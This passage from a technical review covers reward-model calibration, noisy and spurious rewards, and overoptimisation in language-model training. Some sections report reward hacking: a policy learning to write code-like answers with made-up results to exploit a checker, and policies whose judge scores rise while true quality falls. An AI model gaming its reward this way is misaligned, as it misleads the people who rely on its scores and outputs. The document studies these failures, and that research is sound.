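Doubling every margin has the same effect as halving β, because β can be absorbed into the reward (*Aligning language models with human preferences*, 2024). Uniform overconfidence therefore acts like a weaker penalty, and a developer who tries several values of β and keeps the best policy may correct for it without measuring calibration.

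Developers often set β far below 1, so they aren't trying to match the shares of people who prefer each answer. At β = 0.05, a margin of only 0.2, which means 55 percent of people prefer A, multiplies the odds of A by 55.

GRPO complicates this, because it divides the scores by their spread but leaves the penalty alone. In units of the original scores, the effective penalty weight is about β times the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. Vojnovic and Yun mention that a widely used training library sets β to 0.04 by default. The effective weight is then 0.08 on a prompt where the standard deviation is 2, and 0.004 where it is 0.1. The penalty is weakest, relative to the scores, where the reward model sees the least difference between answers. (GRPO's penalty also differs slightly from the standard one, so the exponential formula isn't exact for it.)

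### Overconfidence that varies

Tuning β can't correct overconfidence that differs between prompts. Suppose a reward model is calibrated on chat but doubles its margins on code, and the correct margin is 2 on both:

| Penalty weight β | Odds multiplied by, chat | Odds multiplied by, code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 7.4 |

With the weaker penalty, the policy changes too much on code. With the stronger one, it changes too little on chat.

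Balashankar and colleagues found that the scale of real reward scores varies from prompt to prompt. They scored 100 answers to each of ten prompts and compared the scores with their ranks. The relationship was uneven on most prompts, and how uneven depended on the prompt. One point of reward therefore means different things on different prompts. The test included no human choices, so it doesn't show that the probabilities implied by the scores were wrong.

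To fix this, the researchers replace each score with its rank among the starting policy's answers. With 100 answers to a prompt, there is a 95 percent chance that all the estimated ranks for that prompt are within about 14 percentage points of the true ones. Policies trained on these ranks with PPO won more often on helpfulness and harmlessness for the same amount of change from the starting policy, and did about as well as the best existing methods on summaries. When the researchers also reshaped the ranks to suit best-of-4, the win rate was up to 3 percent higher on helpfulness and 8 percent higher on summaries than with the best alternative.

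A larger reward model judged these results, and it agreed with people on only 76 to 78 percent of pairs. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. If all 100 answers are about equally good, the top one still gets a reward near 1 and the bottom one a reward near 0. GRPO exaggerates small differences in much the same way, and the two methods performed similarly.

Errors can also depend on which language model wrote the answer. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that reward models scored a small Gemma model above much stronger chatbots. They used Chatbot Arena ratings to estimate how often Gemma should beat GPT-4o-mini, then looked for a constant to add to Gemma's scores so that the average Bradley-Terry probability matched that rate. They used the corrected scores to relabel 20,000 answer pairs and trained the reward model further on those pairs.

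Training with the correction raised the most biased reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench from 69.9 to 71.5 percent, while training on the same pairs without it gave 70.0 percent. The least biased reward model got slightly worse after the correction. The researchers also used the most biased reward model, before and after the correction, to choose DPO pairs for a seven-billion-parameter policy. The policy trained on the corrected model's pairs scored 0.6 to 2.6 points higher on four measures of instruction following. These gains are encouraging, but they could be due to chance because the test has only about 500 prompts.

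The correction may also go too far. Emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in the chosen answers as in the rejected ones before the correction, and 0.6 times as often after it. Since the correction changes which answers win, the gains are evidence that fixing a bias in the ranking helps, but they don't show that a better scale helps.

### Adding several rewards together

Scale matters most obviously when a developer adds rewards from different sources. Suppose a medical chatbot earns 1 point for mentioning a dangerous drug interaction, plus a reward model's score, which varies by several points. An answer that mentions the interaction and gets 2.0 from the reward model totals 3.0, so it loses to an answer that omits the interaction but gets 3.5.

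When several rewards are combined, one can dominate just because its numbers are large. GRPO can't fix this because it rescales only the total. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) prevents it by sampling many answers from the starting policy before training and using them to put every reward on a common scale, which then stays fixed. This doesn't determine how much each reward should count, and if most of a reward's spread is noise, rescaling can magnify the noise.

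Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, combine rewards by converting them to probabilities. They choose a reference answer that is good enough, such as a polite refusal for harmlessness. They then score a new answer on each property by the logarithm of the probability that people would prefer it to the reference. If the judgements are independent, the sum of these scores is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good in every respect.

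Their example compares two answers:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of beating the reference on property A | 90% | 45% |
| Probability of beating the reference on property B | 90% | 99% |
| Sum of raw margins | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Probability of beating it on both | 81% | 45% |

The two answers tie on raw margins because a very high score on B makes up for a poor one on A. With the transformed rewards and β = 1, training favors answer 1 by a factor of 1.8.

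The transformation also changes training with a single reward. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99 percent of the time and another 99.9 percent. With raw scores and β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by 10, although Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such answers apart. With the transformed score, the factor is 1.01. Even perfectly calibrated margins may therefore not be the right thing to maximise, because they predict how many people prefer an answer, not how much better it is.

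The method relies on calibration more than ordinary training does. If a reward model doubles its margins, changing β no longer cancels the error, because the logarithm compresses high scores more than low ones. In the experiments, at every penalty strength, policies trained on the transformed sum did better on helpfulness and harmlessness together than policies trained on the raw sum. This supports the transformation but doesn't show how much calibration contributed.

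### Caution, labeling and deferral

A developer can also use a reward model's uncertainty to make training more cautious. One way is to subtract a multiple of the error bar from each score. Suppose answer A scores 3.0 with an error bar of 1.5 and answer B scores 2.5 with an error bar of 0.2. Ordinary selection picks A, but subtracting the error bars lowers A to 1.5 and B to 2.3, so B is picked instead. *RewardUQ* also reviews methods that discard uncertain scores or optimise for the worst plausible case.

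A common way to get error bars is to train several reward models, or several final layers on one model, and measure how much their scores differ. But Bradley-Terry scores include an arbitrary constant, so two models can agree on every margin and still differ by 100 points on every score, which would look like high uncertainty. *RewardUQ* avoids this by adding a term to the training loss that keeps scores close to zero.

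None of the methods in the comparison was consistently best. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that train only a new final layer did much better when they started from an existing reward model. The researchers deliberately trained no policies so they could study the error bars on their own. Their results therefore don't show whether better error bars lead to better policies.

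Error bars can also help a developer choose which pairs people should label. A new label improves the reward model most where the training data has few similar answers, which is where the error bars should be wide. The overall scale of the scores matters little if the developer just picks the 1,000 pairs with the smallest margins, because doubling every margin doesn't change which pairs those are.

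The scale of reward scores matters when someone uses a fixed confidence threshold to decide when to ask a person. Suppose a wrong verdict costs $10 and a human check, which always finds the right answer, costs $1. Asking for a check saves money on average whenever the reward model has more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong. A model that is 95 percent confident on every pair but right on only 75 percent would never trigger a check, and its mistakes would cost an average of $2.50 per pair.

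Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, give figures that show how much such a threshold depends on the subject. They work at FuturixAI, which built the judge they tested, a language model that estimates the probability that a single answer is correct. These are its results on answers to which it gave more than a 90 percent chance:

| Type of question | Answers above 90% | Share correct |
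|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 224 | 94% |
| Following instructions | 197 | 91% |
| Mathematics | 128 | 87% |
| Graduate-level science | 49 | 76% |
| Code | 487 | 74% |

A developer who trusted every answer the judge gave with more than 90 percent confidence would accept about one wrong program in four. The researchers suggest that the judge can't detect some bugs because it evaluates the code without running it. These figures measure how reliable the judge's confidence is, not whether deferring to people improves the final result.

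### Deciding how many answers to sample

The clearest practical benefit of calibration comes from spending less computation on easy questions. If each answer has a probability p of being correct, the number needed to get at least one correct answer with probability C is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

To have a 99 percent chance (C) of getting at least one correct answer, a developer needs to sample 2 answers if each has a probability p = 0.9 of being correct, 7 if p = 0.5, and 44 if p = 0.1. If a reward model estimates p at 0.9 when it is really 0.1, the developer samples 2 answers and has a 19 percent chance of getting a correct one.

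Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, used this rule with process reward models, which score the steps of a solution as well as its final answer. They found that these models often overestimated the chance of success, especially for weak policies and hard problems. To correct this, they had policies complete many partial solutions, counted how often the final answer was right, and retrained the reward model's last layer to predict a range for that rate. They based the number of samples on a cautious estimate near the bottom of the range. They still used the original scores to choose among the finished answers, since ranking doesn't need calibration.

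The table compares their method with always sampling 64 answers, for two policies on each of two mathematics tests:

| Policy and test | One answer | Always 64 | Adaptive, original scores | Adaptive, calibrated scores | Share of the 64 used with calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, MATH500 | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 64% |
| Qwen 7B, MATH500 | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 23% |
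| Qwen 7B, AIME | 8.9% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 18.9% | 91% |
| R1-Qwen 7B, AIME | 14.1% | 26.7% | 14.3% | 18.0% | 96% |

With the original scores, the rule sampled barely more than one answer per question, so accuracy hardly improved. With calibrated scores on MATH500, it kept most of the benefit of sampling 64 answers while using much less computation. On the harder AIME problems, it saved little computation, and accuracy rose for one policy and fell for the other. There were only 60 AIME problems, so those differences may be noise.

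Some of the calibrated version's advantage over the original scores comes from caution, because it used a low estimate of p, while the original scores gave a single estimate with no range. But the original scores were so inflated that the rule could not work without some correction.

### Calibration while the policy changes

A reward model that is well calibrated on test pairs may not stay well calibrated when a language model is trained on its scores, because calibration depends on the mix of prompts and answers, and training changes the answers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that this shift can make scores miscalibrated or easier to exploit.

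*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains the corresponding problem for accuracy. A reward model that can't represent human preferences perfectly has to fit some answers less accurately than others, and it is trained to fit the starting policy's answers. The policy's answers change during reinforcement learning, and the new ones may need a different fit, so even unlimited data from the starting policy wouldn't solve the problem.

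In one experiment, researchers retrained the reward model during policy training, giving more weight to old pairs that the current policy was more likely to write. For a one-billion-parameter policy, the win rate on summaries rose from 62.9 to 73.6 percent, as judged by a gold reward model. But the method also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate test, that change alone accounted for about two thirds of the gain, so the experiment is weaker evidence for updating the reward model than the full gain suggests.

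Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration during training. They fitted a correction to their judge using answers from four other language models, froze it, and trained a small policy on mathematics problems for 100 steps. They used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards, so their size could affect the updates. On the policy's own answers, the judge had an ECE of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge built on the same language model. Its average estimate stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout.

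The policy trained with the better-calibrated judge scored 76.8 percent on MATH500, while the one trained with the ordinary judge scored 75.5 percent. With one training run each, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). The better-calibrated judge also ranked answers more accurately, so even a clear improvement wouldn't have shown that calibration caused it. In 57 percent of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so the policy had little to learn from either judge's scores.

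The judge was no longer well calibrated when the researchers trained a policy only on problems that the policy usually failed. It gave answers to these problems an average 28 percent chance of being correct, but only 17 percent were. The change in prompts probably caused more of this error than the change in the policy, because the correction had been fitted on problems of mixed difficulty. The researchers recommend refitting the correction on about a hundred labeled answers to hard problems. They didn't test this, but refitting on a hundred code answers reduced the judge's ECE on code from 0.142 to 0.090.

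## Why a noisy reward can still train a good model

A reward model that misjudges one pair in four can still train a good model if its errors are as likely to push the policy one way as another. Each update averages over many answers, and a run makes hundreds of updates, so these errors mostly cancel while the correct part of the signal adds up.

Suppose answers that show their working are better than answers that don't, and a reward model ranks each such pair correctly with 75 percent probability, independently of the others. It gets a single pair wrong 25 percent of the time, but it gets the majority of 25 pairs wrong only 0.3 percent of the time.

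Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) state their conclusion in their title, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. A verifier is an automatic checker, such as a program that runs a solution's tests. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) present a theory in which noise changes how fast a policy improves but not where it ends up.

### Random flips

The simplest case is a checker that gives a reward of 1 or 0. Let a be the probability that it accepts a wrong answer and b the probability that it rejects a correct one. A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average, and a wrong one earns a. If correctness is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

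expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × correctness

Subtracting the average reward during training removes the constant a and leaves the true signal multiplied by J = 1 − a − b, which statisticians call Youden's index. As long as a + b is below 1, correct answers earn more than incorrect ones on average, so training still moves in the right direction.

A weaker signal takes more data to detect. The random error in an average of n answers shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so if the signal shrinks to J, n has to grow by a factor of about 1/J²:

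| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | J | Data needed, compared with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times as much |
| 25% | 25% | 0.5 | 4 times as much |
| 40% | 40% | 0.2 | 25 times as much |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No amount is enough |
| 60% | 60% | −0.2 | Training makes the policy worse |

Rad and colleagues calculate that a J of 0.5 only doubles the number of training steps. Their calculation leaves out the random variation from sampling answers in each step. To keep that variation equally small, a developer also needs twice as many answers per step, or four times as much data in total.

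Training can improve a policy even when most of the rewards go to wrong answers. Suppose a policy solves a problem in 5 percent of its attempts, and the checker misjudges 25 percent of correct answers and 25 percent of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the checker rewards about 38 of the 50 correct answers and 238 of the 950 wrong ones, so 86 percent of the rewarded answers are wrong. But each correct answer is three times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one, so training still favors correct answers. Progress is slow, though, because in GRPO the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers falls from 4.6 with a perfect checker to 1.1 with this one.

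Noise slows training without changing its end point only under certain conditions. The policy must sometimes write a correct answer, because training can't reinforce answers that never appear. A KL penalty also makes the end point depend on the noise. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(J/β) under a noisy checker and by e^(1/β) under a perfect one. With β = 0.5 and even odds at the start, a perfect checker leads to 88 percent correct answers and a checker with J = 0.5 leads to 73 percent. With β = 0.05, both figures are above 99.9 percent, so noise has a negligible effect on the end point at the small penalties that developers often use.

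The training budget matters more in practice. Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with randomly flipped rewards. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative, as their theory predicts. But training was short, and noise lowered the final result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, gives the scores as 20.8 with clean rewards and 14.6 to 16.0 with J = 0.3. The 14.6 came from the run where most errors were wrong answers that the checker accepted.

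A developer who knows both error rates can undo the shrinkage by replacing each reward with

(reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

which equals correctness on average. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an accepted answer earns 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. This restores the size of the signal but magnifies the noise just as much, so it adds no information. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) applies a correction of this kind to existing reward models after estimating their error rates from labeled data. According to Gupta and Joshi, one of these models accepted only 2 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39 percent of correct ones, and the correction improved mathematics results by up to 6.7 points.

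### Noisy scores

Most reward models give graded scores instead of a yes or no. Return to the case where the score equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Let ρ be the correlation between the score and the gold reward. For two random answers to a prompt, the difference in score and the difference in gold reward also have correlation ρ. The reward model ranks the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign, and a standard result for normal distributions gives the probability:

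accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

Now apply this to best-of-N. If the highest score lies z standard deviations above the average score, the chosen answer's gold reward lies on average ρ × z standard deviations above the average gold reward. Choosing by the gold reward itself would gain z. The reward model therefore keeps a share ρ of the gain that a perfect one would bring, whatever N is:

| Accuracy against the gold reward | ρ, the share of a perfect model's gain | Gain from best-of-16, in standard deviations |
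|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 1.04 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 1.43 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.68 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.77 |

A reward model with 75 percent pairwise accuracy, halfway between chance and perfect, keeps 71 percent of the gain that a perfect one would give. Its mistakes fall mostly on pairs of answers that are close in quality, where choosing the wrong one does little harm. Sampling more answers can make up the rest, and with about 100 answers this reward model does as well as a perfect one does with 16.

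The formula from Wen and colleagues gave 50 percent at the same accuracy because it divides the real gain by the rise in the reward model's own score, which noise inflates. This ratio is ρ². A developer who watches only the score will therefore expect twice the improvement she gets, even though she gets 71 percent of the possible improvement.

The table uses accuracy against the gold reward, not against human labels, so reading it with label accuracy can make ρ look too low. For a reward model that matches 75 percent of labels, the earlier upper estimate of 87 percent true accuracy would put ρ at 0.92. The formula applies to pairs of answers that the policy itself would write, so a test that pairs strong answers with weak ones will make ρ look too high. The share ρ stays constant for every N only because the noise is normal, and rare, very large errors would change the result.

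### Errors that hardly matter

Some errors do little damage even without averaging. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies how policy gradient training moves probability between answers. In the simplest version of its model, the push on each answer equals the answer's probability times its advantage. A wrong score therefore has almost no effect if the policy almost never writes that answer. Scoring a below-average answer too low is also usually harmless, since training would have made it less likely anyway.

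More surprisingly, an error can help. Suppose a policy starts with these three answers:

| Answer | Starting probability | Gold reward | Push, using the gold reward | Push, if the mediocre answer scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | 1 | +0.007 | +0.010 |
| Mediocre | 60% | 0.5 | +0.114 | −0.006 |
| Poor | 39% | 0 | −0.121 | −0.004 |

With the gold reward, training mostly reinforces the mediocre answer because the policy writes it so often. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stall around such answers for an arbitrarily long time. If a reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at 0, training reinforces only the best answer.

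The proofs cover a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients. Experiments on language models tested the idea using adjusted versions of pairwise accuracy that count harmful errors more heavily. These usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. The argument about rare answers can also stop holding as training continues, because an answer that is rare at the start can become common later.

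### A chatbot trained at 65 percent accuracy

The best-known practical example is *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024), which trained reward models for a Chinese chatbot on about 222,000 human comparisons. The larger reward model, with 32 billion parameters, agreed with carefully checked human preferences on only 65 percent of test pairs. The researchers used PPO to train a 32-billion-parameter policy and asked people to compare it with the version before PPO on 400 instructions. The trained policy won 30 percent of the comparisons, lost 15 percent and tied the rest. The researchers called it "noteworthy" that such a reward model could guide training.

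This is good evidence that 65 percent accuracy can be enough for a real improvement, and unlike most experiments in this field, it relies on human judgement of the result. It doesn't show how much the reward model's errors limited the improvement, since the team didn't train the same policy with a better reward model. The team also improved the reward signal by balancing the training pairs so that longer answers didn't win more often, dropping prompts where the scores barely varied, and subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt.

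The gains were larger in creative writing, where the trained policy won 40 percent of comparisons and lost 8 percent, than in mathematics, where it won 16 percent and lost 14 percent. A reward model with an average accuracy of 65 percent could give a useful signal on some kinds of prompts and almost none on others, and averaging over more answers can't create a signal where there is none. The trained policy's answers were also about 75 tokens longer, so some of its wins may reflect a preference for longer answers.

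### Experiments with flipped rewards

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) deliberately flipped the rewards for a share of the questions while training models to reason. Gupta and Joshi report that clean rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B from 4.8 to 75.9 percent on the MATH500 test. With rewards flipped for 40 percent of questions, the model still reached 72.0 percent. With rewards flipped for 50 percent of questions, it learned nothing, as the formula for J predicts.

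The result at 40 percent looks almost too good, because according to the table above, the policy should need 25 times as much data. The most likely explanation is that most of the rise from 5 to 76 percent came from skills the model already had and only needed to start using, which takes little information. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when only 30 percent of questions had flipped rewards, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning.

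Plesner and colleagues flipped rewards in programming. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and tested it with accurate checks on 90 others. For each prompt the policy wrote 16 answers, and with a set probability the researchers reversed the test results for the whole group. The table shows the highest score in each run, averaged over three to six runs:

| Groups with reversed results | Tests passed |
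|---|---|
| None | 90.0% |
| 10% | 89.4% |
| 20% | 89.6% |
| 30% | 88.0% |
| 40% | 81.7% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| *Before training* | 48.7% |

Up to 20 percent, the loss is too small to measure with these runs. At 20 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 1.2. With half of the groups reversed, the test results carry no information, yet the policy still improved by 11 points. The researchers had left one part of the reward intact, a penalty for answers without a properly marked block of code. The policy could learn the format from that penalty alone, so some of the gain in every row probably comes from better formatting.

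How the flips are spread also matters. When the researchers reversed 10 percent of individual answers instead of 10 percent of whole groups, the score fell to 86.4 percent, although the expected reward is the same in both cases. GRPO's rescaling is a likely explanation. Suppose all 16 answers to a problem are correct. Reversing the whole group leaves 16 equal rewards, so the policy doesn't change. With independent flips at 10 percent, there is an 81 percent chance that at least one answer is marked wrong. If exactly one is, it gets an advantage of −3.9, which pushes the policy strongly away from a correct answer. Groups with all correct answers become more common as the policy improves, so the noise does the most harm when the policy has little left to learn.

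Training settings can further increase the harm from noise. Gupta and Joshi report in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the noise. Those runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty but no limit on how far one update could move the policy. Restoring that limit recovered about 6 points in a short test.

### Random rewards that seem to work

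In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and other researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, unrelated to whether its answers were correct. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. A random reward has a J of 0, so there is no signal to average, and the improvement must have come from something other than the reward's accuracy.

Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations. Shao and colleagues suggest that the limit on update size in GRPO favors whatever the policy already does often, and this model often reasons by writing code, which works well for it. Others suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of a MATH500 problem, it reproduced the rest 54.6 percent of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B did so 3.8 percent of the time. A third group argues that the effect of the limit is too small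 to matter and that strong models in other families also improve.

According to the first two explanations, training drew out habits or memories that the model already had. The gains mostly disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds the same pattern across tasks. Spurious rewards failed for Llama-3.1-8B in mathematics and for both tested models on hard logic puzzles.

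This weakens the rest of the evidence for noisy rewards. If a reward with no information can add 21 points, the policy may have learned very little from a noisy reward that adds 25. A fair test needs a comparison run with random rewards, preferably on a model and benchmark where that run gains nothing. Few experiments meet this standard. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

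### Wrong answer keys

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) challenges another result from *Spurious Rewards*, that a policy improves almost as much when the answer key is entirely wrong. The "wrong" key consisted of answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given and a checker had rejected. Zhu and Kang examined 20 of these answers and found that 8 were correct. The checker had rejected some because the problem had several valid answers, and others because they were in a different format. Zhu and Kang removed the 16.4 percent of the data that was correct or possibly correct and trained on the rest.

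When trained with an answer key that really was wrong, the same model scored 9 points lower on MATH500 than with a correct key, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a policy rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When the key's answers were random numbers, the model ended up 7 to 28 points worse than before training.

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human mistakes in training data. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5.7 to 12.1 percent lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

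Some of these results are milder than "destructive" suggests. With 10 percent of the mathematics answer key wrong, the average score was only 1.5 points lower. Zhu and Kang are right that they found no safe level of noise, but the harm at low levels can still be small. Their more important objection is to using random flips to model real errors. An ordinary checker is a fixed program, so it makes the same mistake every time it is given the same answer.

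That explains why the two sides disagree. Plesner and colleagues redrew the reward flips each time a problem came up, so a policy that met the problem again would probably get a correct signal. A wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer on every pass. The wrong answers in the mathematics experiment were also ones the model tended to give anyway, so it earned 149 percent more reward from the wrong key than from the correct one.

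### Why a reward model's errors don't average out

The weak premise in the averaging argument is independence. If the errors on different answers have a correlation of c, then n answers carry only as much information about the average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones. With c = 0.1, a thousand answers are worth about ten, and no number of answers is worth more than 1/c. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question, which would make the eight worth 1.7, although the difficulty of the question may explain part of it. Adding more judges runs into the same limit. In another experiment they cite, nine leading language models acting as judges provided only about two independent votes.

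Reward errors damage training when they are tied to a feature that only some answers to a prompt have, because an error shared by all the answers cancels out. Suppose a reward model adds half a point to any answer with a bulleted list. Over a million answers, answers with lists still score an extra half point on average, and the larger sample only makes the push toward lists more consistent.

A scalar reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so its errors aren't strictly random. They can still act like random errors if they vary from answer to answer with no pattern the policy could learn. Training on many labels makes such a pattern more likely, because labelers' careless mistakes average out but their shared preferences, such as a liking for length, remain.

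*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and patterned errors in the answer checker by training small models on arithmetic. Moderate random errors only delayed learning. But when the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6 percent instead of 85.6 percent, because the model learned to write code-like answers with made-up results.

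The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a reward is good enough. ChatGLM improved with a reward model that was 65 percent accurate. In the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, reward models with quite different benchmark scores produced about equally good policies. Yet Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment where judges with accuracies of up to 81 percent made a policy worse, and only those at 92 percent or above improved it. These accuracies come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable, but no single threshold would fit all three results.

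Plesner and colleagues saw the same problem when they replaced their random flips with language models as judges. Each judge read a program and predicted whether it would pass its tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached 87.1 percent, close to the result with accurate checks. With a four-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked early at 70.4 percent, well below its score when 40 percent of groups had reversed results. It then fell to 65.2 percent while the scores the judge gave it kept rising.

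## How optimisation finds a reward model's errors

A policy can get worse while its scores rise because training amplifies some of the reward model's errors and suppresses others. The policy learns to write overrated answers more often and underrated ones less often, so the errors on underrated answers soon stop mattering. Best-of-N has the same bias, since an overrated answer is more likely to be selected. The main objection to calling an imperfect reward model good enough is that pairwise accuracy is an average over the answers in a test, while users get the answers favoured by selection or training, where overrated answers are more common.

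Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets the highest score, and the reward model ranks all other answers correctly. It can misjudge a random pair only if the pair contains a bad answer, which happens about 0.2 percent of the time, so its accuracy is about 99.8 percent. Best-of-N picks a bad answer whenever there is at least one among the N:

P(bad answer chosen) = 1 − 0.999^N

The table compares this reward model with one that is 75 percent accurate because its scores contain normally distributed noise. The table assumes that the quality of ordinary answers follows a normal distribution and that a bad answer is 3 standard deviations below their average. Gains are in standard deviations of quality.

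| Answers sampled | Chance that the 99.8% model picks a bad one | Average gain, 99.8% model | Average gain, 75% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.69 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.98 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.71 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | −3.00 | 2.72 |

The more accurate reward model does better when choosing among up to about 150 answers. With more answers than that, the noisy model does better, and eventually the accurate one does far worse than picking an answer at random.

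Best-of-N depends on a very small part of the score range. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that with N = 64, about half of the chosen answers come from the top 1 percent of scores. Reward model errors confined to that 1 percent can therefore spoil about half the results while hardly changing pairwise accuracy.

A reward model can also get most pairs wrong and still pick good answers. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses reward models that reverse the order of only the best or only the worst answers. One model ranks the best tenth of answers correctly and above the rest, but reverses the order of the other nine tenths. It gets 81 percent of random pairs wrong, yet its best-of-64 picks are better than 98.4 percent of the policy's answers on average, almost the same as a perfect reward model's. Another model reverses the order of only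 the best tenth. It gets 99 percent of pairs right, but its best-of-64 picks are better than only 91.5 percent of answers on average.

Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for training with a KL penalty. They find that ranking the top 10 percent of answers correctly is nearly enough once the policy has moved a moderate distance from its starting point. Their analysis assumes that equally good answers always get equal scores, which no real reward model achieves.

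### How fast large errors become rare

Whether sampling more answers eventually does harm depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Gui and colleagues work this out for a score that equals the gold reward plus an independent error, where the gold reward has an upper limit. The middle columns show how likely an error is compared with one that is a point smaller:

| Distribution of errors | An error of 5 compared with 4 | An error of 11 compared with 10 | Best-of-N as N grows |
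|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.1% | 0.003% | Keeps improving |
| Laplace | 37% | 37% | Levels off above the starting average |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 46% | 69% | Eventually falls back to the starting average |

If a reward model's errors are normally distributed, an extremely large error is so improbable that an extremely high score must come partly from real quality. If the errors follow a heavy-tailed distribution, such as Student's t, very large errors are rare but not much rarer than large ones, so an extremely high score is almost no evidence of quality.

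The assumption that errors are independent of answer quality matters just as much. If a reward model's errors are larger on bad answers, most of the highest scores go to bad answers, and even normally distributed errors can make best-of-N worse than a random choice. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, one of the reward models that failed this way was 83 percent accurate.

Real reward models fail less often than these examples might suggest. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks from Frick and colleagues' PPE test set, which has 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as good as the average answer. All six exceptions were on one task, writing short Python programs. On that task, for example, Eurus-RM-7B's picks were correct most often at N = 2 and 5.9 percentage points less often at N = 32.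 The picks of three other reward models, including the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, got worse as soon as there was a second answer to choose from, and their accuracy fell by 7.6 to 17.1 points.

These results also partly support the use of accuracy. The researchers measured how well two statistics predicted where a limit on N would help, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their own measure of quality among the top scores reached 0.98, and ranking accuracy reached 0.97. In practice, a reward model with a fault among its top scores often ranks answers poorly elsewhere too. But 32 answers per prompt are too few to reveal an error that occurs once in 1,000.

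### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation in 2022 with the gold model described earlier. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Two formulas fitted the gold reward:

best-of-N: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The researchers fitted a and b to the data separately for each method. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how soon it starts to fall. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so d is 1.4 at N = 16 and 2.4 at N = 1,000. They chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

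By calculus, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) under best-of-N and at d = e^(a/b − 1) under reinforcement learning. The whole gain disappears at twice the peak distance under best-of-N and at about 2.7 times the peak distance under reinforcement learning. The distances aren't comparable between methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement.

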